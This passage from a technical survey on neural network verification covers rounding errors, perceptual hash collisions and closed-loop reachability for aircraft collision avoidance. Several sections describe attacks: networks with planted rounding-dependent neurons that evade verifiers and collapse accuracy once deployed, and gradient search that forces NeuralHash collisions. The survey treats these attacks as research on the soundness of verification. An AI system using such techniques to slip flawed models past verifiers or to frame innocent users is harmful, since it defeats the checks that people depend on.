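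Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, had already found prompts that come close to colliding. They compared a sequence of ones with the same sequence plus one more 1. If the information about a token's position fades with distance, the two hidden states get arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer. In Gemma 7B, the difference neared the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. Pairs that nearly collide are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample of prompts can easily miss them. This result is compatible with the theorem, because two states can differ in exact arithmetic by too little for the computer to represent.

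Lower precision makes collisions more likely. Von Strauss found none among the sampled prompts when the hidden states had full precision or 8 bits per number, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The results probably differ because rounding the states can merge them directly, while rounding the weights changes the function but leaves the states precise.

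A gap between the states also makes it possible to recover a prompt from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm SIPIT tries candidate tokens one position at a time and accepts the one whose state matches the observed state within a tolerance. The answer is unique if the tolerance is less than half the smallest distance between two candidates' states. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

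A model can be injective and still have hidden states that no prompt produces. Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden state, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues from the same theorem that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. An analysis that allowed such states could produce spurious collisions.

### Directed rounding

A verifier's own rounding can make its analysis unsound. Suppose a verifier bounds the network k(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ on [0, 1] using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and rounds each bound to the nearest representable number. Both ends of the first layer's interval become 100,000,000, so the verifier computes an output interval of [0, 0] instead of the exact image, [0, 1]. If outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden, the verifier misses a real collision.

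Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The first layer's upper bound then becomes 100,000,008, the next 32-bit number above 100,000,001, and the output interval becomes [0, 8]. This interval contains the exact image, but it would cause a false alarm if outputs of 5 or more were forbidden. With 64-bit numbers, the same method gives [0, 1].

Many verifiers pass part of their work to an optimisation solver that doesn't use directed rounding. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in such solvers to build networks that a verifier can certify despite a hidden flaw.

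Tsao and Talbot built JET, a constraint solver that uses directed rounding on graphics processors. It describes the network and the forbidden outputs as constraints on intervals, then narrows these intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no witness. Otherwise, JET tests the box's midpoint, then splits the box and continues. It stops splitting a box if it can't settle it and the box is at most 10⁻⁶ wide. In that case, JET returns "unknown" unless it finds a witness elsewhere.

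They compared JET with four other verifiers on nine competition problems, with five minutes per problem. They turned off the attacks that normally run first to search for a witness. On two problems where other tools found a witness, α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported at least once that none existed. The CPU version of PyRAT uses directed rounding and made no such mistake, but it finished only one of the nine problems, partly because switching rounding modes is slow.

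JET gave no wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that it is sound. It solved two problems, both by finding a witness, and ran out of time on the other seven. It never reported that a network was safe, so the test could not have revealed a false proof. The other tools' wrong answers show that their proofs can be wrong when no attack finds the witness first, but those answers alone don't establish that rounding was the cause.

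### Proofs that do not cover the deployed network

Directed rounding ensures that the bounds contain the exact outputs, but the deployed network has its own rounding errors. Suppose the network k must always output a positive number on [0.5, 1]. Its exact image is [0.5, 1], so a 64-bit verifier with directed rounding correctly proves the requirement. If the deployed network uses 32-bit arithmetic, however, it outputs 0 for every input in the region. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published an attack in 2021 that exploits such differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

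Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, claim that soundness for the exact network doesn't imply soundness for the deployed one. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact outputs, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary.

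The order of addition matters because rounding happens after each addition. Let ω = 2⁵³. Above ω, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so ω + 1 rounds to ω. In exact arithmetic, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + ω − ω equals 4 in any order.

| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval with directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + ω − ω | 4 | [4, 4] |
| ω + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − ω | 0 | [0, 8] |

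If the verifier adds in the first order and the deployed network adds in the second, the verifier's interval [4, 4] does not contain the network's actual output, 0. Neural network libraries choose the order based on the hardware, the batch size and other details, and with parallel processing it can change from run to run.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network and in the same number format. If the network could use any order, some sums have a deployed output outside the interval. Adding the numbers in decreasing order, or in decreasing order of absolute value, doesn't solve this. They suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. More precise methods based on zonotopes or linear bounds have the same problem, since for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic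 or a slightly wider version of it.

Szász and colleagues planted a small neuron in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The neuron adds constants whose computed sum depends on the number format or the order of addition. With one value of the sum, the network works normally and classifies 98.11% of the test pictures correctly, but another value activates a hidden mechanism that changes the predicted classes and reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

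They ran the three order-based networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also tested ten verifier configurations on all the planted networks, using the first 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of these images.

| Planted sum | Environments that triggered the change | Verifiers that missed it |
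|---|---|---|
| Precision: ω + 1 − ω | the number format it was built for | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1: 15 groups of four ω/4, one 1 and four −ω/4 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2: 512 copies of 1/256, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3: 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers detected Order 1 because interval arithmetic in the usual left-to-right order includes its harmful value. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order 2 to luck, for example because a verifier used unusually wide intervals or added the terms in a different order.

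These results mainly concern networks from untrusted sources. An attacker chose weights such as 2²⁴ or 2⁵³ to make rounding errors large, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights. None of the eight environments triggered Order 3, so for that network the experiment shows a gap in the proofs but no failure. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it matters mainly when an output is very close to the forbidden set.

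Szász and colleagues don't propose a practically sound verifier, but they expect one would need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

A verifier could also widen each interval using a standard bound on rounding error. If each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, adding n numbers in any order changes the result by at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. For 32-bit numbers, u = 2⁻²⁴, so a neuron that adds 100 numbers between −1 and 1 needs a margin of only about 0.0006 at each end of its interval. For Order 3, the margin is about 1,026, so the interval around the exact sum of 512 includes the harmful value 0. Adding such margins at every step would cover all orders of addition, provided the verifier accounted for the number format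 and for rounding in the multiplications. However, the margins would accumulate from layer to layer and could cause new false alarms.

### Replaying a witness

Replaying a witness can also give different results in exact and floating-point arithmetic. Exact rational replay runs the network with fractions instead of rounded numbers. Every floating-point number is a fraction (the 64-bit version of 0.1 is exactly 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵), and a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers with zero, so the output is also an exact fraction. The fractions get longer with each layer, but a single run is usually practical.

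Rational replay can confirm exact equality. For the two-output network above, it shows that the input (6/17, 10/17) produces exactly (½, ½), which no run with binary floating-point numbers could check. Rational replay doesn't work for activations such as the sigmoid, whose values are generally irrational. For these, the analyst can evaluate the network at the witness using interval arithmetic with directed rounding. If the resulting interval lies inside the forbidden set, the witness is real. Intervals of non-zero width can show that two outputs differ or that they match within a tolerance, but not that they are exactly equal.

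The analyst has to run the witness on the deployed system to find out what that system does, using the same number format, software, hardware and batch size. In Szász and colleagues' experiments, the Order 1 network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten together. Testing a witness alone could therefore give a different result from normal operation.

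| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis with directed rounding | no input gives a forbidden output in exact arithmetic | what the deployed system does, unless the analysis covers its number format and order of operations |
| Exact rational replay | the witness gives a forbidden output, or two outputs are equal, in exact arithmetic | whether the deployed system gives the same result |
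| Replay on the deployed system | this system can give the forbidden output for this input | other inputs, and the same input under other settings |

If the order of operations varies between runs, one forbidden output confirms the collision on the deployed system, but a run without one doesn't rule it out.

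## Hash collisions and overlapping preimages

Photo-matching services compare pictures by short codes, which match if they are identical or differ only slightly. A collision occurs when two different pictures have matching codes. One verification method looks for collisions by computing which pictures could produce each code, then checking whether the resulting sets overlap.

### Perceptual hashes and match thresholds

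A perceptual hash is a short code designed so that similar pictures get similar codes. With a cryptographic hash, by contrast, changing one pixel changes the whole code. Online platforms compare the perceptual hash of each uploaded picture with the hashes of known illegal pictures, which lets them recognise cropped or compressed copies.

If f computes the hash, two pictures x and x′ match when the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at most a threshold Δ. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes, which for bits is the number of positions where they differ. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, use these thresholds for three well-known systems:

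| System | Hash | Threshold Δ |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ (Facebook) | 256 bits | 90 |
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | 144 numbers | 1,800 |
| NeuralHash (Apple) | 96 bits | 20 |

A filter can fail through evasion, where an altered copy of a listed picture no longer matches it, or through collision, where an unrelated picture does. Collisions can cast suspicion on innocent users or flood reviewers with false alarms. If a service also keeps a list of approved pictures, a collision with one of those can let an illegal picture through.

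Some collisions must exist, because there are far more pictures than hashes. NeuralHash takes pictures of 360 by 360 pixels in three colours, so it has more than 10⁹³⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs but only 2⁹⁶ possible hashes, or about 10²⁹. Collisions matter in practice if they occur among the pictures people use, or close enough to those pictures for an attacker to find them.

### Forced collisions on NeuralHash

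In 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photos on users' devices before they reached iCloud. A neural network turns each photo into 128 numbers, and each of the hash's 96 bits records the sign of one weighted sum of those numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore use gradient search to look for collisions.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and altered 10,000 photos to match the hashes of 20,580 dog photos, which stood in for the list of illegal pictures. They produced real collisions for 90.81% of the altered photos, matching all 96 bits of a dog photo's hash, often with changes that were hard to see.

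Pairs of images can also have identical hashes without an attack. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two such pairs in ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Yang, Liu and colleagues note in their review of earlier attacks that PDQ and PhotoDNA are also vulnerable to forced collisions.

### How CertPHash trains a network

CertPHash trains a neural network to reproduce the hashes of an existing system, such as PDQ, while limiting how much small changes to a picture can affect them. It also trains on rotated, cropped and compressed copies, each with the original picture's hash as the target. The training loss has three terms:

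- *Anti-evasion.* When each pixel may change by up to ε, a verifier computes an upper bound on the distance between the network's hash and the target hash. The loss is this bound.
- *Anti-collision.* For two different pictures, the verifier computes a lower bound L on the distance between their hashes after such changes. The loss is max(0, Δ − L). With Δ = 90, a bound of 60 costs 30, and a bound of 90 or more costs nothing.
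- *Functionality.* This term penalises wide intervals in the hidden layers and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Its weight falls to zero while ε rises to its final value.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic combined with tighter linear relaxations, as in other certified training. Without the anti-collision term, training could produce a network that gives every picture the same hash, since such a network can never be evaded.

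Yang, Liu and colleagues compared CertPHash with two other networks. One was trained in the ordinary way, only to reproduce the hashes, and the other was trained adversarially, using the results of attacks in place of the verifier's bounds.

To check a trained network for evasion, the verifier bounds the hashes of all slightly altered versions of a picture and tests whether they stay within Δ of the original hash. For CertPHash trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this check succeeded for 99.90% of the test pictures at ε = 8/255. The collision check works in reverse, from hashes to pictures.

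### Bounding a preimage backwards

CertPHash does this with INVPROP, a method that Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) developed in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. Given a set of outputs defined by linear constraints, INVPROP computes a set of inputs that contains the whole preimage, meaning every input whose output lies in the given set. It picks a weighted sum of the input coordinates and finds a lower bound on that sum over the preimage. Bounding each coordinate from below and above in this way gives a box that contains the preimage.

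For example, let the output of the difference network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) be at least 0.5, with x in [−1, 1]. The exact preimage is [0.5, 1]. Repeated bounding finds it in four rounds:

1. On [−1, 1], ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1 and ReLU(x) ≥ 0. So 0.5 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 1, which gives x ≥ −0.5.
2. On [−0.5, 1], the upper line of the triangle relaxation for ReLU(2x) drops to (4x + 2)/3. For this to be at least 0.5, x must be at least −0.125.
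3. On [−0.125, 1], the upper line is (16x + 2)/9. Since ReLU(x) ≥ x, f(x) is at most (7x + 2)/9, so x is at least 2.5/7, or about 0.357.
4. On [0.357, 1], both neurons are on and f(x) = x, so x ≥ 0.5.

INVPROP avoids a slow linear-programming solver by adding the output condition, scaled by a multiplier γ ≥ 0, to the quantity it is bounding. The multiplier works like the β in α,β-CROWN. In round 1, every allowed x satisfies 0.5 − f(x) ≤ 0, so x ≥ x + γ(0.5 − f(x)). With γ = 1 and the bound f(x) ≤ x + 1, the right side is at least −0.5, so x ≥ −0.5.

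Each round tightens the ranges, as refinement does when it assumes a forbidden output. Kotha and colleagues found that, on one control problem, repeating the process shrank the computed set by four orders of magnitude relative to the true preimage.

INVPROP's result can still be too large because it is a convex set, while a preimage may consist of separate pieces. For inputs in [−1, 1], the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) produces outputs of 0.9 or more only on [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1]. The smallest convex set containing both pieces is all of [−1, 1], so even perfect bounds can't exclude x = 0. Splitting the input region separates the pieces but requires more computation.

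Computing preimages precisely is harder than finding a single witness. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, point out that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. They use randomised decision trees to find regions that approximate the preimage with high confidence. Such an approximation could suggest where two preimages overlap, but it can't prove them disjoint because it has a small chance of error.

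### What an overlap proves

For each test picture xᵢ, CertPHash bounds the set of pictures whose hashes lie within Δ of f(xᵢ). It then flags a collision between two test pictures if their own hashes don't match but their computed sets overlap. *CertPHash* calls these overlaps "certified collisions" in its introduction and "potential collisions" in its results section. Only "potential" is justified, because both computed sets are over-approximations and their overlap may contain no picture that matches both hashes.

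The network |x| on [−1, 1] gives an example with Δ = 0.1:

| Input | Hash | Exact preimage of the matching hashes | Smallest convex set around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | [−0.3, −0.1] and [0.1, 0.3] | [−0.3, 0.3] |

The convex sets overlap, so the check flags a collision. The exact preimages are disjoint, so the collision is spurious.

The hashes alone refute this collision. If some input x lies in the exact preimages of both xᵢ and xⱼ, then f(x) is within Δ of both f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ). By the triangle inequality, f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ) are then at most 2Δ apart. Any flagged pair whose hashes are more than 2Δ apart is therefore spurious. In the example, the hashes are 0.8 apart and 2Δ is 0.2. Once the hashes are known, the test takes one subtraction per pair and needs no bounds.

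The number of flags this test removes depends on the threshold. Two random 256-bit strings differ in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If PDQ hashes of unrelated pictures behaved like random strings, nearly every pair would differ in more than 40 places, so the test would remove nearly every flag at Δ = 20. At the usual threshold of 90, a pair must differ in more than 180 places for the test to remove its flag, which would almost never happen. For NeuralHash, with 96 bits and a threshold of 20, the test would remove about 94% of pairs under the same assumption.

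Pairs between Δ and 2Δ apart need more work. If a continuous network has a single output, their preimages always overlap, because some input between xᵢ and xⱼ produces the value halfway between the two hashes. With many outputs, the hash can change along a curved path that stays away from the halfway point. The analyst then has to search for a picture that matches both hashes, or refine the preimage bounds until they separate.

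### Certified rates and attack results

Yang, Liu and colleagues ran the collision check on the MNIST test images, using four-layer networks that imitate PDQ. They also attacked the same kinds of network. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | No collision, Δ = 1 | No collision, Δ = 20 | No collision, Δ = 90 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
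| Adversarial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56.99 |
| CertPHash | 98.25 | 95.72 | 95.41 | 21.36 |

Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the zeros to loose bounds, so the zeros don't mean that every picture in the first two rows has a real collision. At Δ = 1, any flagged pair whose hashes are more than 2 apart is spurious. If these networks' hashes usually differ by more than that, most of their flags at this threshold were false alarms.

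It is tempting to estimate the false-alarm rate by subtraction. For the adversarially trained network, the check certified nothing and attacks succeeded on 56.99% of pairs, which would leave 43.01% as false alarms. But the two experiments tested different things:

- *Changes to the pictures.* The collision check looked for any picture that matches both hashes and has every pixel within 96/255 of the original. The attacks altered one picture and limited the total size of the change, which averaged about 0.7 in Euclidean distance.
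- *Pairs.* The check used the whole test set. Each attack aimed at the picture with the nearest hash among those showing a different digit.
- *Outcomes.* An attack that fails within its limit of 100 steps leaves the pair undecided.

The CertPHash row shows why the subtraction fails. At Δ = 90, the check flagged 4.59%, but attacks succeeded on 21.36%. A sound check flags every real collision, so the two percentages can't refer to the same collisions. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require running both methods on the same pairs with the same allowed changes, then determining whether the flags that no attack confirmed are real collisions.

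The *CertPHash* paper also doesn't specify whether its percentages count pictures or pairs. With 10,000 test pictures, 4.59% would be either 459 pictures or about 2.3 million pairs.

For photographs, the only evidence about collisions comes from attacks, because the backward calculation didn't scale to the larger networks. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, attacks succeeded on 89.75% of pairs with ordinary training, 21.73% with adversarial training and 18.69% with CertPHash. CertPHash's advantage over adversarial training was much smaller than on the digits. Another experiment tested whether 6,000 harmless portraits could be altered to match explicit images. Against the most robust CertPHash network, the attack never succeeded when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, but it succeeded for 21.28% of the portraits when the limit was 32/255.

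### Whether disjoint preimages rule out the attack

The attack that CertPHash is meant to prevent starts from a picture xⱼ and changes each pixel by at most ε, so that the result x′ matches another picture xᵢ. Disjoint preimages rule this out if xⱼ also has a certificate against evasion:

1. Suppose the attack succeeds. Then f(x′) is within Δ of f(xᵢ), so x′ lies in the preimage for xᵢ.
2. The evasion certificate guarantees that f(x′) is within Δ of f(xⱼ), so x′ also lies in the preimage for xⱼ.
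3. The two preimages therefore overlap, which contradicts the assumption that they are disjoint.

Step 2 fails without the certificate, because the attack could move x′ from the preimage for xⱼ into the one for xᵢ. This gap is minor on the MNIST digits, since 99.90% of them have a certificate at ε = 8/255.

A larger gap comes from the limit on the inputs. To get tight bounds, Yang, Liu and colleagues searched for the preimage for xᵢ only among pictures with every pixel within 96/255 of xᵢ. But x′ is a slightly altered copy of xⱼ, which may look nothing like xᵢ. If xᵢ and xⱼ differ by more than 104/255 at any pixel, x′ is still more than 96/255 away from xᵢ there after a change of 8/255, so it is outside the searched region and the check can't detect the attack.

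The network |x| shows how the check can miss a collision. Let Δ = 0.1, xᵢ = 0.8 and xⱼ = −0.65. The hashes are 0.8 and 0.65, which don't match. Changing the input by up to 0.1 changes the hash by at most 0.1, so both inputs are safe from evasion. If the search covers only inputs within 0.4 of each original, the two regions are [0.4, 1] and [−1, −0.25], which are disjoint, so the check reports no collision. But moving xⱼ to −0.72 gives the hash 0.72, which matches 0.8.

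The same limit makes the certified rates hard to interpret. Two searched regions are disjoint whenever the originals differ by more than 192/255 at some pixel, regardless of the network. Most pairs of MNIST digits should have such a pixel, because the strokes are nearly white and the background is black. This could explain why CertPHash's rate falls by less than three points when the threshold rises from 1 to 90. But it doesn't fit the zero rates for the other two networks, since the limit should separate most of their pairs too. The experiment may have applied the limit differently from the paper's description. The artifact appendix by Yang, Liu and colleagues lists a script for repeating the check.

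A forward calculation can rule out the attack without computing any preimages. Let d be the distance between the hashes of xᵢ and xⱼ, and e a certified upper bound on how far the hash of xⱼ can move under the allowed changes. Then f(x′) is at least d − e away from f(xᵢ), so the attack is impossible if d > Δ + e. For example, with Δ = 90 and e = 10, any pair whose hashes are more than 100 apart is safe. The evasion check already computes the bounds that give e. The argument holds however different the two pictures look.

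### Later tests of CertPHash

CertPHash's collision check considers only pairs whose hashes don't already match. A network that gave all pictures nearly the same hash would leave no pairs to check, even though it would be useless as a filter. Two later papers suggest that CertPHash's imitation of PDQ comes close to doing this on ordinary photographs.

In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how evenly the hash bits vary across 1,000 COCO photographs. Their measure, per-bit entropy, is 1 if every bit is 1 for half of the photographs, and 0 if no bit changes between photographs. Plain PDQ scored 1.00, while two versions of CertPHash scored 0.50 and 0.43. They conclude that the lower entropy may raise the risk of collisions.

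Their figures imply a stronger result. If a bit is 1 in a fraction p of the pictures, two random pictures differ in that bit with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half the bit's entropy. An average entropy of 0.50 over 256 bits therefore limits the average distance between two hashes to about 64, well below the threshold of 90. Since distances can't be negative, more than a quarter of all pairs must be within the threshold, and the share may be much higher.

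*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured that share directly on pairs of unrelated pictures. In their configuration, CertPHash's version of PDQ matched 100% of the pairs, and its version of PhotoDNA matched 5.9%. Six other perceptual hashes matched at most 0.1%. These are real collisions between unaltered pictures. The result may not apply to the handwritten digits used in the original PDQ experiments, because Sun and colleagues tested photographs and computer-generated images.

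Both papers propose defences, mainly against evasion. Jiang and colleagues mix PDQ's internal measurements with a fixed random rotation before turning them into bits, which makes the bits harder to flip and keeps the entropy at 1.00. Sun and colleagues leave the network unchanged. They slightly alter each picture before publication, then compare pictures many times with random noise added and take a majority vote. This guarantees that a match survives any change up to a Euclidean size of about 0.3, but it leaves CertPHash's collision rates almost unchanged, at 100% and 5.7%.

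### Collision resistance

Cryptographers call a function *collision-resistant* if collisions may exist but no efficient algorithm can find one. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) ask whether a neural network can have this property. In their setting, the data are fixed and the weights are the input, so a collision is two different sets of weights that produce the same labeling of the data.

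The network has a single layer with N weights, each 1 or −1, and is applied to P random data points. Its activation is a square wave that alternates between −1 and 1 as its input grows. If P is smaller than N, there are more sets of weights than sets of labels, so collisions must exist.

The argument that collisions are hard to find is based on how they are arranged. For suitable settings, groups of collisions at certain intermediate distances from one another almost never occur, which is called an overlap gap property. Stable algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the data change slightly, fail because they would have to produce such a group at some point. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that other efficient algorithms fail too. In their experiments, two search methods stopped working before the predicted gap appeared.

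The argument doesn't cover pairs of weights that are almost identical. Benedetti and colleagues therefore first pass the input through an error-correcting code, which turns similar inputs into clearly different ones. A perceptual hash can't do this, because it has to give similar pictures similar codes. NeuralHash also lacks the rapidly switching activation, and gradient search found collisions for most of the photos tested. Those attacks had to match a given hash, which is at least as hard as finding any two pictures that collide.

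Even if a network is collision-resistant, a verifier could flag possible collisions that nobody can confirm or refute by searching. The shrinking networks that Benedetti and colleagues study certainly have real collisions, but every efficient search might fail to find one.

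## Whether the colliding inputs can occur in operation

A box of inputs contains every combination of values within its intervals, but some of those combinations may never occur in the system that uses the network. A collision can therefore be real for the network and still never occur in operation.

Suppose a network receives readings x₁ and x₂ from two sensors that measure the same temperature, and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the square where both readings run from 0 to 1, the input (1, 0) gives the output 1, so a collision with outputs of 0.5 or more is real. But if the readings never differ by more than 0.1 in operation, the output never exceeds 0.1, and the analyst can rule out the collision by adding the condition |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 to the region. The proof then depends on the readings staying that close, and a broken sensor could still lead to the input (1, 0).

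### Closed-loop reachability

When a network controls a machine, its commands help determine its later inputs. The network takes the machine's state, such as its position and speed, as input and outputs a command. The command moves the machine to a new state, which becomes the next input. One step of this closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(xₜ)), where xₜ is the state at step t, N(xₜ) is the network's command, and f gives the next state.

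*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how to analyse such a system by repeating a one-step over-approximation:

1. Start with a set X₀ that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Compute a set X₁ that contains every state the system can reach from X₀ in one step.
3. Check whether X₁ overlaps the unsafe states.
4. Repeat from X₁ to get X₂, and so on.

If none of the sets up to X_T overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for T steps. If a step adds no states outside the sets already computed, the proof covers all later times.

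From the second step on, the analysis starts from a set that is already too large, so the excess can grow with time even if the system is stable. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller's output is N(x) = ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), which equals x/2, and the next state is x − N(x) = x/2. If the state lies in [−r, r], interval arithmetic correctly puts the controller's output in [−r/2, r/2], but the subtraction then gives [−1.5r, 1.5r]. After ten steps from [−1, 1], the real states lie within 0.001 of zero, while the computed interval is about [−58, 58].

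The wrapping effect, which makes boxes grow from layer to layer, also makes them grow over time. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin:

(x₁, x₂) → ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

If a box has half-width r, the box around its copy rotated by 45° has half-width (r + r)/√2 = √2 r. Drawing a new box around the result at every step therefore multiplies the width by √2 per step, although rotation doesn't enlarge anything.

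| Steps | Real half-width | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

If states with x₁ ≥ 3 are unsafe, the analysis flags a collision at step 4, but x₁ never actually exceeds 1.41. Splitting the starting square into pieces delays the false alarm, but the box around each piece still grows by a factor of √2 per step, so delaying it by two more steps takes twice as many pieces along each side.

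The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies the wrapping effect as the cause of rapidly growing errors in early methods that alternated between analysing the network and the physical system. Newer methods keep formulas across steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) contrasts *concrete* reachability, which computes a new set at each step and keeps no record of how it was derived, with *symbolic* reachability, which bounds each state by linear formulas in the starting state and the errors added at each step. In the rotation example, the formulas after four steps are −x₁ and −x₂, so the computed half-width is 1 instead of 4. The drawback is that each step adds new error terms to the formulas.

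Harapanahalli and colleagues preserve the link between state and command in another way. To find how fast the upper end of a state's interval moves, they bound the network's command only for states at that end. In continuous time, the computed interval can then shrink when the actual range of states shrinks. They applied the method to a vehicle that a network steers around a circular obstacle, and plotted 100 simulated trajectories against the computed set.

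### Two aircraft studies from 2019

VerticalCAS is a simplified, open-source system inspired by ACAS Xa, which warns airline pilots of approaching aircraft. Every second, it gives one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

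Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, checked single decisions. They counted an advisory as unsafe if the aircraft might be unable to avoid a near miss even by switching to the strongest climb or descent one second later. The network must not give such an advisory when a safe one exists. The solver Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, or about 9.4%. In two-thirds of these counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict".

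Reluplex is a complete verifier, so the network really does give these advisories. It is less certain that a near miss would follow, because Julian and colleagues enlarged the unsafe regions in three ways:

- They treated climb rates in groups 2 feet per second wide and assumed the worst rate in each group.
- They replaced curved boundaries with straight lines.
- They assumed that the aircraft might never regain horizontal separation.

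A counterexample in the added part of a region violates the requirement but might not lead to a near miss. To test the effect of the straight lines, the queries for advisories that follow "clear of conflict" were repeated with lines that enlarged the regions and with lines that shrank them. Each version gave 1,476 counterexamples, so the straight lines probably did not cause them. The other two assumptions could still account for some counterexamples.

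Many counterexamples lie near a point where the region requiring a climb meets the region requiring a descent. To meet the requirement, the network would have to switch advisories exactly at that point, which a trained approximation can't be expected to do. Julian and colleagues call this too strict and hope that a relaxed requirement will eliminate "spurious counterexamples". In the strict sense, these collisions are real because the network gives the wrong advisory. But the queries don't show whether an aircraft that had followed the earlier advisories would ever reach that point.

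Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, addressed this by following encounters over time. They trained new networks for VerticalCAS and assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. They divided the possible altitude differences, climb rates and times until the aircraft lose horizontal separation into 653,600 cells. The analysis then works as follows:

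1. For each cell, the verifier ReluVal determines which advisories the network might give somewhere in the cell.
2. The analysis assumes that each of these advisories is possible from every point of the cell.
3. It bounds where the aircraft could be one second later and marks every cell that overlaps this region.
4. It repeats this for the marked cells until it marks a near miss or the set of marked cells stops changing.

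Steps 2 and 3 can both cause spurious collisions. If the network advises a climb in one half of a cell and a descent in the other, the analysis allows both advisories from every point in the cell. Marking whole cells also enlarges the set each second, as boxing does in the rotation example. To limit this growth, Julian and Kochenderfer add a slanted constraint. For altitude difference h and climb rate v, the sum 2h + v one second later equals 2h − v now, whatever the acceleration, so they can bound the sum without knowing what the pilot does.

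The result depends on how closely the pilot follows the advisories. If the acceleration stays within 5 ft/s² of the expected value, the analysis proves that no near miss can occur, with at least 101 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft meet. With a tolerance of 6 ft/s², the computed separation falls to 12 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer note that this near miss could be due to over-approximation, so it is undecided whether a near miss can occur at 6 ft/s².

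They also allowed for a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late, which made many near misses reachable in the analysis. The weakness is probably real, because they describe how such a near miss can happen. The network advises a descent while the pilot, still following earlier advice to climb, passes above the intruder. The network then reverses its advice. Preventing a second reversal removed all the near misses.

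Wrapping is worse for HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns. It measures positions relative to the pilot's own aircraft, so each turn rotates the computed box, and the analysis then puts a new box around the result. With exact turn rates, the analysis proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but with a slightly larger tolerance it computed a near miss. New networks that alert more often were provably safe with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second.

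When both aircraft had the same speed, the analysis could not prove safety. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this to over-approximation, which let the intruder come closer than it really could. They add that safety can't be proved in general if the intruder is at least as manoeuvrable as the other aircraft, because the intruder could chase it. The failure at equal speeds therefore doesn't show whether a near miss is possible.

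The cell method would lose less precision if the network gave the same command everywhere in a cell. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes research that trains controllers to do this, so that the analysis never needs to over-approximate the network. The paper's own method, ReachECO, uses failed proofs to decide where to modify a controller, then verifies the modified version. If a proof failed because of a spurious collision, ReachECO may change a command that was already safe.

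### Narrow gaps

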